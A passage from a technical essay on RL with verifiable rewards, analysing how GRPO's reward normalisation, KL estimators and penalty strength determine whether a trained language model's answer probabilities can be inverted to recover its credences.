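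Keeling and Street's second claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can train a small separate network to read a model's internal activity as it processes a statement and predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. The activity must therefore carry some information about truth, but that information need not work as a degree of belief. Keeling and Street note that the network could make the same predictions from desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

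The third claim is that, even if models have credences, current methods may not measure them. How often a model gives an answer depends on the temperature, which the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that the training temperature, typically 1, might be the natural choice. But it isn't always 1 in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled their training responses at 0.6. Even once a temperature is chosen, Keeling and Street find no account of why credences should reliably show up in the distribution of answers.

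The formula for the trained probability is a candidate for that missing account, because it gives an exact relation between answer probabilities and a reward rate. But it does not show whether the model has any internal state that represents that rate.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines credence more directly, through answer probabilities. The researchers ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and divide by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If the model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise says something else, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

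Keeling and Street consider essentially the same rule and reject it. One objection is that it discards replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies on purpose, so that one can still ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, which seems a fair answer. The other objection is harder to answer. Two wordings of the same question can produce different probabilities, and the rule gives no way to decide which wording to trust. The recovered number has this problem too, because two wordings that the policy responds to differently belong to different question classes, which may have different shares.

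RLVR creates another difficulty for this definition. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state counts as a belief only if it is supposed to be true. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to predict text, so they don't qualify, but fine-tuning for truthfulness can change what they are for. A correctness-only reward with an accurate answer key ties training to truth about as directly as possible, so by this argument RLVR models are among the best candidates for having beliefs. But RLVR also makes the probability of agreeing differ from the chance of being right, by an amount that depends on β.

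The model described earlier, with a credence of 0.8 in A, ends up choosing A 73% or 99.8% of the time, depending on β. If choosing A means agreeing with a claim, the proposed definition implies that the 99.8% version believes the claim much more strongly than the 73% version, although both had the same information.

Hofweber and colleagues also say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence. Suppose the prompt includes evidence that lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.4, and that training covered questions with such evidence. Agreement falls from 73% to 55% in the first version and from 99.8% to 17% in the second, so the belief that looked stronger is much easier to overturn. The inverse returns 0.8 without the evidence and 0.4 with it for both versions, so it behaves more like a credence than the raw probability of agreeing does.

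### A credence or a record of reward

The best reason to call the recovered number a credence is that it functions partly like one. It guides the model's answers, since an answer with a higher p(y) gets a larger boost from training. It can also respond to evidence, because evidence in the prompt can move a question into a class with a different share. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which treats belief as a quantity defined by its function, found that models were confident when given relevant evidence and much less so when given irrelevant evidence. Economists often go further and define credences as whatever numbers make sense of an agent's choices. Inverting a policy is similar, although Keeling and Street think researchers usually have a real mental state in mind.

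However, training can produce the number without giving the model anything like an opinion. A policy can answer A 59.9% of the time without an internal state that represents 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues regard fine-tuning as a modification from outside rather than the model's rational response to evidence.

The memorised false statements illustrate this. Models often proposed a false statement in their reasoning, retracted it and still reached the correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal found that the models recalled these retracted statements almost exactly as well as the ones they had let stand, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. A reasoner who had just rejected a statement would be less confident in it, but the reward reinforced everything in the response.

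Separating a credence from a record of reward requires looking at what the model does in situations where training never rewarded it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal that attributing beliefs to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, rather than on a single verbal report. Use is the condition most in doubt here, because the recovered number comes from only one kind of behaviour, answering questions in the training format.

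Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, developed a method that could test it. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models.

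Smolin and Wilder inferred the degree of belief from the models' responses rather than from log-ratios. Their result therefore suggests that capable models have a degree of belief that a recovered number could match, but not that the number does match it. The natural next step is to replace their inferred degree of belief with the recovered number and test how well it predicts the same decisions.

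Bets are especially useful because the right choice isn't always to repeat the rewarded answer. A model with a credence of 0.6 in A should accept a bet that wins two points if A is correct and loses one if not, and refuse a bet that wins one and loses two. A model that only had a habit of answering A would have no reason to treat the two bets differently. Training two copies of a model on the same questions with different values of β would also help. If the recovered number is a credence, the copies should bet alike even though one answers A far more often.

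Success in a new question format would be weaker evidence. The false statements in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment carried over from free text to multiple choice, but the model could have simply learned which answers were rewarded and given them in both formats. The one-question experiment leaves a similar doubt. Training with the wrong answer, 4, as the key led to 57.0% accuracy on a standard mathematics test, compared with 73.4% when the key was 12.7. These scores don't show whether the model ever used 4 as the cube root of 2048 in another problem.

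An easier check is to ask the model for a probability. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined did. If the stated probability differs from the recovered number and the model's bets follow the stated one, the recovered number is a record of reward, and the stated probability is the better estimate of the credence.

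## Identifying the rule that training applied

The exponential inverse applies only to one objective, expected reward minus a policy-first penalty. Many developers who report a value of β have trained on a different objective. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, usually rescales the reward on each question and has a penalty that acts like a reference-first one. Putting the correct β into the exponential inverse can then give the wrong credence.

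### How GRPO scores responses

For each question, GRPO samples a group of G responses from the current policy, grades them and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If six of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A group whose rewards are all the same has no effect.

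Subtracting the group's average reward only slightly changes the inverse. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), without division by the standard deviation, the expected update is (G−1)/G times the gradient of the success rate, where G is the group size. The factor is below 1 because each response's reward is included in the average subtracted from it. The penalty isn't scaled down, so the effective β is G/(G−1) times the stated one. With groups of eight, ignoring this difference would give a recovered credence of 0.5875 instead of 0.6.

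Dividing by the standard deviation matters much more. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability s, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(s(1−s)), so the division multiplies the gradient of s by about 1/√(s(1−s)). This factor is 2 when s is 0.5 and about 10 when s is 0.99. Training therefore maximises 2·arcsin√s, the function whose slope is 1/√(s(1−s)), instead of s. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) both derive this result. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, still maximises s.

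The change affects the inverse even on a single question, although 2·arcsin√s rises whenever s does. The inverse depends on the relative strength of the reward and the penalty, which now varies with the policy's own success rate.

### Mroueh's recursion

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where this leads when the reward is 0 or 1 and the penalty is policy-first. At each step, the best new policy is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential, but the exponent depends on the success rate of the previous policy. In terms of log-odds, the success rate follows the recursion

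logit s(new) = logit s0 + 1/(β·√(s(old)·(1 − s(old))))

where s0 is the reference policy's success rate. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root, since otherwise the formula breaks down at 0 and 1.) With β at 1 and s0 at 20%, the success rate goes to 75%, then 72%, then 70%, and settles at about 68%. This is a fixed point, a value that the recursion maps to itself. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than s0, but there can be more than one, and some starting points and values of β never settle.

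The textbook objective would have shifted the log-odds by 1/β. Under Mroueh's recursion the shift is at least 2/β, because √(s(1−s)) is at most ½. If the question had two possible answers, the exponential inverse would turn the 68% into an impossible credence of 1.57.

Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, with β at 0.1 and groups of 16. Average success on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The gap between each question's success rate and its predicted fixed point narrowed during training and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. But with β that small, the recursion's fixed point is above 99.99% even for a question that the model first solved 1% of the time, so the policy was still far from the limit. The success rates were also measured on held-out questions, and the software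 may not have applied a policy-first penalty.

### The penalty that GRPO usually applies

Training code can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because it would have to sum over every possible response. It estimates the divergence from sampled responses, and GRPO's usual estimator, known as k3, is

k3 = π0/π − 1 − ln(π0/π)

The average of k3 over the trained policy's outputs equals KL(π‖π0). In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so k3 is 0.072 for A and 1.614 for B. The average is 0.9 × 0.072 + 0.1 × 1.614, or 0.226, which is the correct divergence.

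Using k3 to update the policy causes a problem. A change in the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the value of k3 for each output and how often each output appears. GRPO puts k3 in the loss and differentiates it, which captures only the change in value. When ln π rises by a small amount, k3 changes by (1 − π0/π) times that amount. Averaging over the policy's outputs multiplies this factor by π, giving π − π0. The π term contributes nothing to the average because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The remaining term is the gradient of KL(π0‖π), which pulls the policy towards each output in proportion to its reference probability.

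Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that GRPO's penalty is essentially the reference-first divergence, KL(π0‖π), and say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this. They call this divergence "reverse", a name usually given to KL(π‖π0). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, reach the same result and use "reverse" in the same way. They list TRL, the open-source library that Mroueh used, among the projects that may be affected.

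With a reference-first penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by 1/(1−x) instead of an exponential:

π(y) = π0(y)/(1 − x(y)), where x(y) = (p(y) − average reward)/β

This version of the formula applies to rewards that GRPO has not divided by the standard deviation. The average reward is taken over the trained policy's own answers, so x is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. Tang and Munos confirmed the formula in small simulations where they could calculate the best policy exactly. Policies trained with k3 in the loss converged to the reference-first optimum rather than the exponential one.

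If exactly one of K listed answers is correct, the inverse is

p(y) = 1/K + β × (average of π0/π over the K answers − π0(y)/π(y))

This inverse has the same structure as the exponential inverse, with −π0/π in place of the log-ratio. For the question with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a β of 0.05 now gives trained probabilities of 0.935, 0.046 and 0.019. The ratios π0/π are 0.535, 6.535 and 10.535, and applying the inverse to them recovers the original chances.

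The third answer appeared once in 55,000 replies under the policy-first penalty. Under the reference-first penalty, it appears once in 53, often enough to estimate its probability by counting. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound that explains the difference. As β falls, the probability of everything except the best answer can shrink roughly in proportion to β under a reference-first penalty, but it shrinks exponentially under a policy-first penalty.

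The reference-first inverse is more sensitive to measurement errors, though. Overestimating the third answer's trained probability by a factor of two would raise its recovered chance from 0.10 to 0.28, but only to 0.12 with the exponential inverse.

### One credence under four rules

Training can either divide the reward or leave it undivided, and it can use either of two penalties, so there are four possible rules. Suppose a class of questions has two possible answers, and answer A is correct for 60% of the questions. Suppose also that the reference policy gives A half the time and that β is 0.04, the TRL default that Vojnovic and Yun cite.

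Moving a little probability from B to A affects the expected reward at a rate of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is 0.2 here. Training stops changing the policy when the penalty grows at the same rate. A policy-first penalty grows at a rate of β × (logit π − logit π0), and a reference-first penalty grows at a rate of β × (π − π0)/(π(1 − π)).

If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it does so separately for each question. The success rate is π on questions where A is correct and 1 − π on questions where B is correct, so the standard deviation is √(π(1−π)) on both. The pull of the reward therefore averages (2p − 1)/√(π(1−π)) over the class.

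| Reward | Penalty | Condition for training to stop | Trained probability of A | Credence from the exponential inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | Policy-first | 2p − 1 = β(logit π − logit π0) | 0.993 | 0.600 |
| Not divided | Reference-first | 2p − 1 = β(π − π0)/(π(1−π)) | 0.910 | 0.546 |
| Divided | Reference-first | 2p − 1 = β(π − π0)/√(π(1−π)) | 0.990 | 0.592 |
| Divided | Policy-first | 2p − 1 = β(logit π − logit π0)·√(π(1−π)) | No stable value below 1 | None |

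The exponential inverse turns 0.910 into 0.546, which is less than half as far from ½ as the correct value. Since 0.546 is a possible credence, nobody could tell from it alone that the rule was wrong. The opposite mistake is easier to catch, because the reference-first inverse for undivided rewards turns 0.993 into 1.98, and a credence cannot exceed 1.

The 0.592 for ordinary GRPO is close to the correct value only by coincidence. If A were correct for 90% of the questions, the exponential inverse would return 0.648 for divided rewards with a reference-first penalty, and 0.574 for undivided rewards with the same penalty. It would still return 0.9 for undivided rewards with a policy-first penalty, the case it correctly inverts.

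In the last row of the table, the policy-first penalty opposes the reward more strongly as π approaches 1, but this opposition grows more slowly than the factor of 1/√(π(1−π)) on the reward. With π0 at 0.5, the right-hand side of the condition never exceeds about 0.66β, so a stable value below 1 exists only if 2p − 1 is at most 0.66β. For β at 0.04, this means a credence between about 0.487 and 0.513. Outside that range, training drives the probability of the more likely answer towards 1.

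For a credence of 0.6, a β of 0.5 would be strong enough to stop the trained probability at 0.707. The exponential inverse would convert this to 0.72. A second balance point, at 0.994, is unstable, so a policy that got past it would continue to 1.

Real groups are finite, which softens this result in theory. When π is close to 1, most groups contain only one distinct answer and contribute nothing, so the average effect of the reward levels off at √(G−1) times its undivided strength. With groups of 16 and β at 0.04, the probability of B would stop falling at about one in 260 million. In principle, that probability would still encode the credence, but few people could measure it or would trust it.

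### When only the ranking survives

Vojnovic and Yun report that, for large groups and two answers, the trained probability depends on the reference policy, on β and on which answer has the higher expected reward, but not on how much higher it is. With π0 at 0.5 and β at 0.04, their formula gives 0.9996 whether A's chance of being correct is 0.51 or 0.99, which is more discouraging than the 0.990 in the table. If this applied to correctness-only training, we could recover only a ranking of the answers from the trained policy, not a credence.

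The result depends on an assumption about the variance of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun write it as

σ² = (r(A) − r(B))² × π(1 − π)

where r(A) and r(B) are the expected rewards. This counts only the variation that comes from sampling different answers. It is right if every A in a group earns exactly 0.6 and every B exactly 0.4, as a judge that awards partial marks might do. The gap of 0.2 then appears in the advantage's numerator and again in its standard deviation, and cancels.

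On any one question, a correctness check gives one of A and B a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, so the size of the difference is always 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation leaves only its sign, which loses no information because the size never varies. This division happens within each question. The 60% credence describes the whole class of questions and enters afterwards, when training averages over questions where the sign is positive and questions where it is negative.

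A third possibility is that the check is random for each response, so that each A in the same group has its own 0.6 chance of earning the reward. This could happen if a program's tests passed or failed at random. The variance is then larger than in the other two cases, and the trained probability is 0.953. The same β, reference policy and expected rewards can therefore lead to 0.9996, 0.990 or 0.953, depending on where the uncertainty in the reward comes from. This kind of randomness also matters when a model states probabilities as its answers. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfidence about random outcomes to the same division.

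The inverse for GRPO depends on the group size G as well as β. In groups of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the two rewards differ, so the division's only effect on the balance between reward and penalty is to remove the (G−1)/G correction. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for such groups gives 0.910 in the 60% example, the same as for undivided rewards. Averaging over every possible number of correct responses gives 0.962 for groups of eight and 0.972 for groups of 16, both well below the large-group value of 0.990. Applying the large-group inverse to 0.972 would recover 0.558 instead of 0.6. The exact calculation for the actual group size is a short sum.

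### Other estimators, and where the penalty goes

The common alternatives to GRPO's k3 are k1, the simplest estimator, which is the log-ratio ln(π/π0), and k2, which is half the square of k1. Developers can put an estimator in the loss, as GRPO does, or subtract it from the reward. Putting it in the loss accounts for changes in the estimator's value but ignores changes in how often each output appears, while subtracting it from the reward does the reverse.

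| Estimator | Place | Effect on training | Which inverse applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Policy-first penalty | Exponential |
| k1 | Loss | No penalty on average, only noise | None |
| k2 | Loss | Policy-first penalty | Exponential |
| k3 | Loss | Reference-first penalty | 1/(1−x) |
| k3 | Reward | Distorted penalty, training collapses | None |

The table assumes that the answer is a single token and that the reward is not divided by its standard deviation. With k1 in the loss, each output's k1 value changes at the same rate as its log probability. These changes average to zero, so a developer could report a β of 0.1 for a run that had no working penalty. The k2 estimate of the divergence is wrong on average but has the right gradient, and *KDRL* (2025) notes that the k3 estimate is right on average but has the wrong gradient. An accurate graph of the divergence during training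 is therefore no evidence that training penalised it.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, it became unstable at several values of β, and with k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at all four values they tried. One likely reason for the collapse is that k3 is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward penalises an output that has become rarer than in the reference policy, which makes the output rarer still.

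Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable versions. KL(π0‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the policy became more concentrated with k1 in the reward. Both differences are expected from the two formulas, but the experiment doesn't show that either policy reached its predicted distribution.

Putting k1 in the reward is standard in some other algorithms, such as RLOO and Reinforce++ (*SeRL*, 2025). RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it is the closest of the common algorithms to the textbook objective.

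When k1 is in the reward, GRPO's division also applies to the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the objective, and all three models trained this way in the paper collapsed. In theory, if groups are large and each answer has only one wording, the division keeps only the sign of the combined reward gap. The likelier answer's logit then rises by 1/β, the point at which the penalty cancels a full reward of 1. The exponential inverse would therefore return a credence of 1 in that answer, whether its share of the class was 51% or 99%.

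### Penalties on tokens and on whole responses

The formulas so far treat an answer as a single choice, which is accurate for a model that replies with one letter. For longer replies, most training code calculates the penalty token by token. The divergence between two policies over whole responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. An early token affects this sum partly by changing which tokens come later, and therefore how large the later penalties are. Tang and Munos, and separately Yao and colleagues, show that a penalty placed in the loss at each token leaves this effect out, so it is not equivalent to a penalty on the whole response.

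Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in two ways. The first leads to text close to what the reference policy would write, and the second to text far from it. A penalty on whole responses would discourage the second beginning because of this later divergence, but a token-level penalty in the loss doesn't, so the second beginning becomes too likely. If training used k2 in the loss and someone applied the exponential inverse to whole responses, the error in the recovered difference in credence would be β times the difference in later divergence. With β at 0.04 and a divergence difference of 5, answers reached from the second beginning would look 0.2 more likely to be correct than they are.

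With k3 in the loss, the 1/(1−x) rule holds separately at each token, with p(y) replaced by the chance that the response will turn out correct after that token. Multiplying the factors across tokens doesn't give 1/(1−x) for the whole response. Shah and colleagues note that the sum over tokens isn't a reference-first divergence between whole responses either, because the earlier tokens come from the trained policy, not the reference.

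The inverse can still work at the token where two answers first differ. If a model has to choose between 12.7 and 12.8, the answers are identical up to the last digit, so one can apply the inverse to the probabilities of 7 and 8 given the preceding text. The result is a credence conditional on that text, including any reasoning in it.

After GRPO has divided the reward, Yao and colleagues restore the missing effect by subtracting from each token's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. On mathematics problems, their largest model performed better, had a more varied policy and drifted less than with the usual penalty in the loss. This is a more faithful policy-first penalty, but it does not restore the exponential inverse, because the reward is still divided. The resulting rule is the one in the last row of the four-rule table, and with a small β it has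 no stable value below 1 in the large-group limit.

### Finding the rule in practice

A statement like "we used GRPO with β = 0.04" is compatible with most of these rules. Computing the inverse also requires knowing whether the code divided by the standard deviation, how large the groups were, which KL estimator it used, and whether the estimator went into the reward or the loss. For an open-source run, these details can usually be found in the configuration file. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in three popular libraries, and found that a fourth, Prime-RL, seemed to have removed its KL loss term.

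GRPO's clipping matters less than the penalty. It limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy, and the calculations by Mroueh and by Vojnovic and Yun leave it out. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that clipping doesn't move a fixed point, because a policy that has stopped changing never reaches the limit. Samples from an outdated copy of the policy are a bigger concern, because with them none of the combinations that Shah and colleagues studied gives an exact policy-first gradient for whole responses.

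If the configuration is unavailable but the training code still runs, a small experiment can identify the rule. One could train on an artificial question class with a known 60:40 split and see whether the probability of A settles near 0.993, 0.910, 0.972 or some other predicted value. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on a 9-billion-parameter model that answered four-option questions with a single letter, so its probabilities could be read directly from its logits. They used no KL penalty but gave a bonus for varied answers, which kept the policy from settling on one option in only some runs. In each of the 12 runs where theory gave an exact prediction, the absolute errors in the four probabilities added up to at most 0.018. With division by the standard deviation, they had to find the predicted fixed point numerically, and each probability came within 0.01 of its predicted value in groups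 of four and eight.

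## Finding the strength of the penalty

Someone who has identified the training rule still needs β to convert log-ratios into credences. Developers who use a penalty usually report β as the "KL coefficient". It is small in published recipes, and zero in many of them.

### Published values

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 and for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model.

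*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, omits the penalty. It argues that the penalty is meant for RLHF, where a learned reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the reference policy saves memory and computation. *DAPO* (2025) also omits the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway.

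Later practice varies. *F-GRPO* (2026) follows *DAPO*, but it also tried penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 for comparison, and 0.001 worked better. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to resist false mathematical claims, uses 0.001 and describes it as low. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths, so that model has no single β to look up.

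Many developers keep their training library's default penalty. In TRL, the default for GRPO is now 0, not the 0.04 that Vojnovic and Yun cited, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. In verl, another popular library, the penalty is off by default, according to its *Config Explanation*.

| Source | KL coefficient | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Groups of 64 |
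| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Groups of 16; new reference policy every 400 steps |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject | Weak or no penalty can work better for mathematics |
| *Euston* | 0.001 | Groups of 8 |
| *DAPO* | No penalty | Reward of 1 or −1 |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | No penalty | Reward of 1 or 0 |
| *F-GRPO* | No penalty | 0.001 was best in comparison runs |
| TRL default | 0 | Doesn't load a reference model |
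| verl default | No penalty | 0.001 if the user adds a penalty to the loss |

The printed coefficient isn't always the right β to use in the inverse. A reward of 1 or −1, as in *DAPO*, makes the gap between right and wrong answers 2 instead of 1. If a developer added a penalty to such a reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the effective β would be half the coefficient. If a developer used verl's adaptive controller, which changes the coefficient during training, the configuration file gives only the initial value. For a penalty subtracted from the reward, verl's sample configuration has a coefficient of 0.005, but verl describes the default as 0.001.

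### How an error in β spreads

With two answers, the exponential inverse is ½ plus β/2 times the change in logit, so an error in β multiplies the credence's distance from ½ by the same factor. Doubling β turns a credence of 0.6 into 0.7 and a credence of 0.7 into 0.9. Using verl's β of 0.005 for a run that used 0.001 would turn 0.6 into 1. With K answers, the error multiplies each credence's distance from 1/K.

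Overestimates of β are easier to catch than underestimates. Doubling β turns a credence of 0.8 into 1.1, which is impossible, so a few questions on which the model is confident will expose the mistake. An underestimate never pushes a credence outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, halving β turns 0.99 into 0.745.

### Estimating β from the model

If the developer hasn't published β, the log-ratios themselves set an upper bound. Two credences can't differ by more than 1, so

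β ≤ 1/(largest difference in log-ratios between two answers to the same question)

The bound is close to the true β if the model is nearly certain about at least one question. If β is 0.04, a question with credences of 0.98 and 0.02 has a log-ratio difference of 24, which gives a bound of 0.042. But the bound depends on the most extreme measurement. Underestimating the less likely answer's trained probability by a factor of 100 would lower the bound to 0.035 and wrongly rule out the true β.

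With three or more answers, requiring every credence to be at least zero can give a tighter upper bound on β. The earlier three-answer example had log-ratios of 0.304, −0.296 and −0.696. The largest difference is 1, so the simple bound is 1. But the third answer's credence would be negative at any β above 0.714, so the tighter bound is 0.714. The true β was 0.5.

We can estimate β from labelled questions, whose correct answers we know. Suppose there are 1,000 two-answer questions, the log-ratios favour one answer by 10 on every question, and that answer is correct on 700 of them. The inverse then requires 0.7 = ½ + β × 10/2, so β is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.003.

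In real data, log-ratio differences vary from question to question, so the general method is a linear regression through the origin. The outcome for each question is ½ if the first answer is correct and −½ if it isn't, and the predictor is half the log-ratio difference. The slope is β. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, would fit the wrong curve because the inverse is linear in the log-ratios.

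The fitted slope already includes the reward scale and the correction for group size. If the points don't follow a straight line, training probably used a different rule. For a reference-first penalty with undivided rewards, the same regression works with −π0/π in place of the log-ratio.

Random errors in the log-ratios flatten the regression line. If their variance is a quarter of the variance in the true differences, the estimate of β will be 20% too low. If the labelled questions are a different mix from the training questions, the slope will partly reflect that difference. The fit also makes the recovered credences roughly match the labels, so testing them requires a separate set of labelled questions.

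### What survives without β or labels

Even if β is unknown, the log-ratios rank the answers to a question by credence and give the relative sizes of the gaps between credences. In the three-answer example, the gaps between successive log-ratios are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gaps between the credences must be in the ratio 3 to 2 (the actual gaps were 0.3 and 0.2). Only the first log-ratio is above their average, so only the first answer has a credence above 1/3. Combined with the upper bound on β, this puts its credence between 0.333 and 0.714.

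Some comparisons between questions are also possible. If two questions each have two possible answers, and the log-ratio difference is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, then the credence is twice as far from ½ for the first. This requires β to have been the same for both, which might not be true of a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 if the questions come from different subjects.

### Training without a penalty

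If β is exactly 0, the best policy shows only which answer is most likely. Values just above 0 aren't much more informative about questions that the model can tell apart. Dymetman proves that as β approaches 0, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct outputs, so wrong answers have zero probability in the limit.

Dymetman also suggests thinking of β as a target success rate. On a question with a fixed answer, a policy-first penalty lets training raise the log-odds of success by 1/β. If the reference policy gets a question right 20% of the time, a target of 90% corresponds to a β of 0.28. With β at 0.04, the target for the same question is less than one error in 10 billion replies.

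Models don't come close to such targets. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. These were not training questions, but the size of the shortfall suggests that something other than the penalty was limiting the policy. Training may have ended before the policy reached the limit set by the penalty.

### When stopping early acts like a penalty

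In one idealised case, stopping early has exactly the same effect as a penalty. Natural policy gradient is a version of policy gradient that measures each step by how much it changes the output probabilities, not the model's parameters. Suppose the policy has a separate raw score for each answer. Without a penalty, each step of natural policy gradient adds η × p(y) to the score of answer y, where η is the step size, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. After t steps from the reference policy, the total is ηt × p(y), so

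π(y) = π0(y)·exp(ηt·p(y)) / Z

This is the exponential formula with β equal to 1/(ηt). A run of t = 100 steps with a step size of η = 0.1 would have an effective β of 0.1, although its configuration file would set β to 0.

Stopping early also matters when there is a penalty. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, prove that each step of natural policy gradient multiplies the distance to the best policy's scores by 1 − ηβ. It follows that

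effective β = β / (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t)

With a stated β of 0.04 and a step size of 0.1, the effective β is 0.121 after 100 steps and 0.041 after 1,000. Using the stated value at step 100 would recover a credence of 0.533 instead of 0.6. Wang, Shan and colleagues also show that momentum, which averages recent gradients, speeds up this decline within a safe range, so the effective β also depends on the optimiser's settings.

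Ordinary policy gradient leads to a different formula. It changes each answer's score by η × π(y) × (p(y) − average reward), so the scores of rare answers hardly move. With two answers and many small steps, the inverse becomes

p = ½ + (x + sinh x − x0 − sinh x0) / (2ηt)

where x and x0 are the logits of π and π0, and sinh x is (e^x − e^(−x))/2. The table compares the two methods for a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, with ηt at 10.

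| Credence in A | Trained probability, natural policy gradient | Trained probability, ordinary policy gradient | Exponential inverse of the ordinary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.881 | 0.717 | 0.547 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.604 |
| 0.99 | 0.99994 | 0.935 | 0.633 |

The exponential inverse still ranks the three credences correctly, but it puts them too close together. No choice of β would fix this, because each row needs a different factor. The relative sizes of the gaps are therefore wrong too.

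Real training matches neither method exactly, because a network's answers share parameters and its optimiser rescales the gradients. The learning rate also can't be used as η, because it applies to the network's parameters, while η applies to the scores of whole answers. Using it for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, would give an effective β of 32. An answer's logit could then have moved by only about 0.03, far too little to explain the rise in accuracy. For a run that stopped early, regression on labelled questions is a more realistic way to find the effective β, if a single value fits at all.

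### How sampling limits the recovery

A small β also makes the less likely answers very rare. Suppose someone draws N replies to questions in one class. The most common answer can appear at most N times, and an answer has to appear at least once to be counted, so the largest ratio of trained probabilities that they can measure is about N. If the reference policy gave the two answers equal probabilities, the exponential inverse can't resolve a difference in credence above about

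β × ln N

An answer that never appears shows only that the difference is probably at least this large. For a million replies and two possible answers, the limits are:

| β | Largest measurable difference | Highest measurable credence | Replies needed to see the other answer once if the credence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.78 | About 150 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.507 | About 10^87 |

Drawing more replies hardly helps. A billion replies instead of a million would raise the largest measurable difference from 0.014 to 0.021 when β is 0.001.

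Reading tiny probabilities from the model's output scores avoids counting replies, but sampling also limits training. R1-Zero's training used 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Even if every question had belonged to the same class, an answer with a probability much lower than one in 5.3 million would probably never have come up. Neither the reward nor a penalty estimated from samples could then have acted on it directly, so its output score would mostly reflect side effects of training on other answers. With β at 0.001, an answer's probability falls below one in 5.3 million once the difference in credence exceeds about 0.015.

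The limit is much less severe for the reference-first penalty that GRPO usually applies. With β at 0.001, a credence of 0.6 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the less likely answer would still appear about once in 400 replies if the rewards are not divided, and about once in 1,500 with GRPO's division and groups of 16.

### Reference policies that change during training

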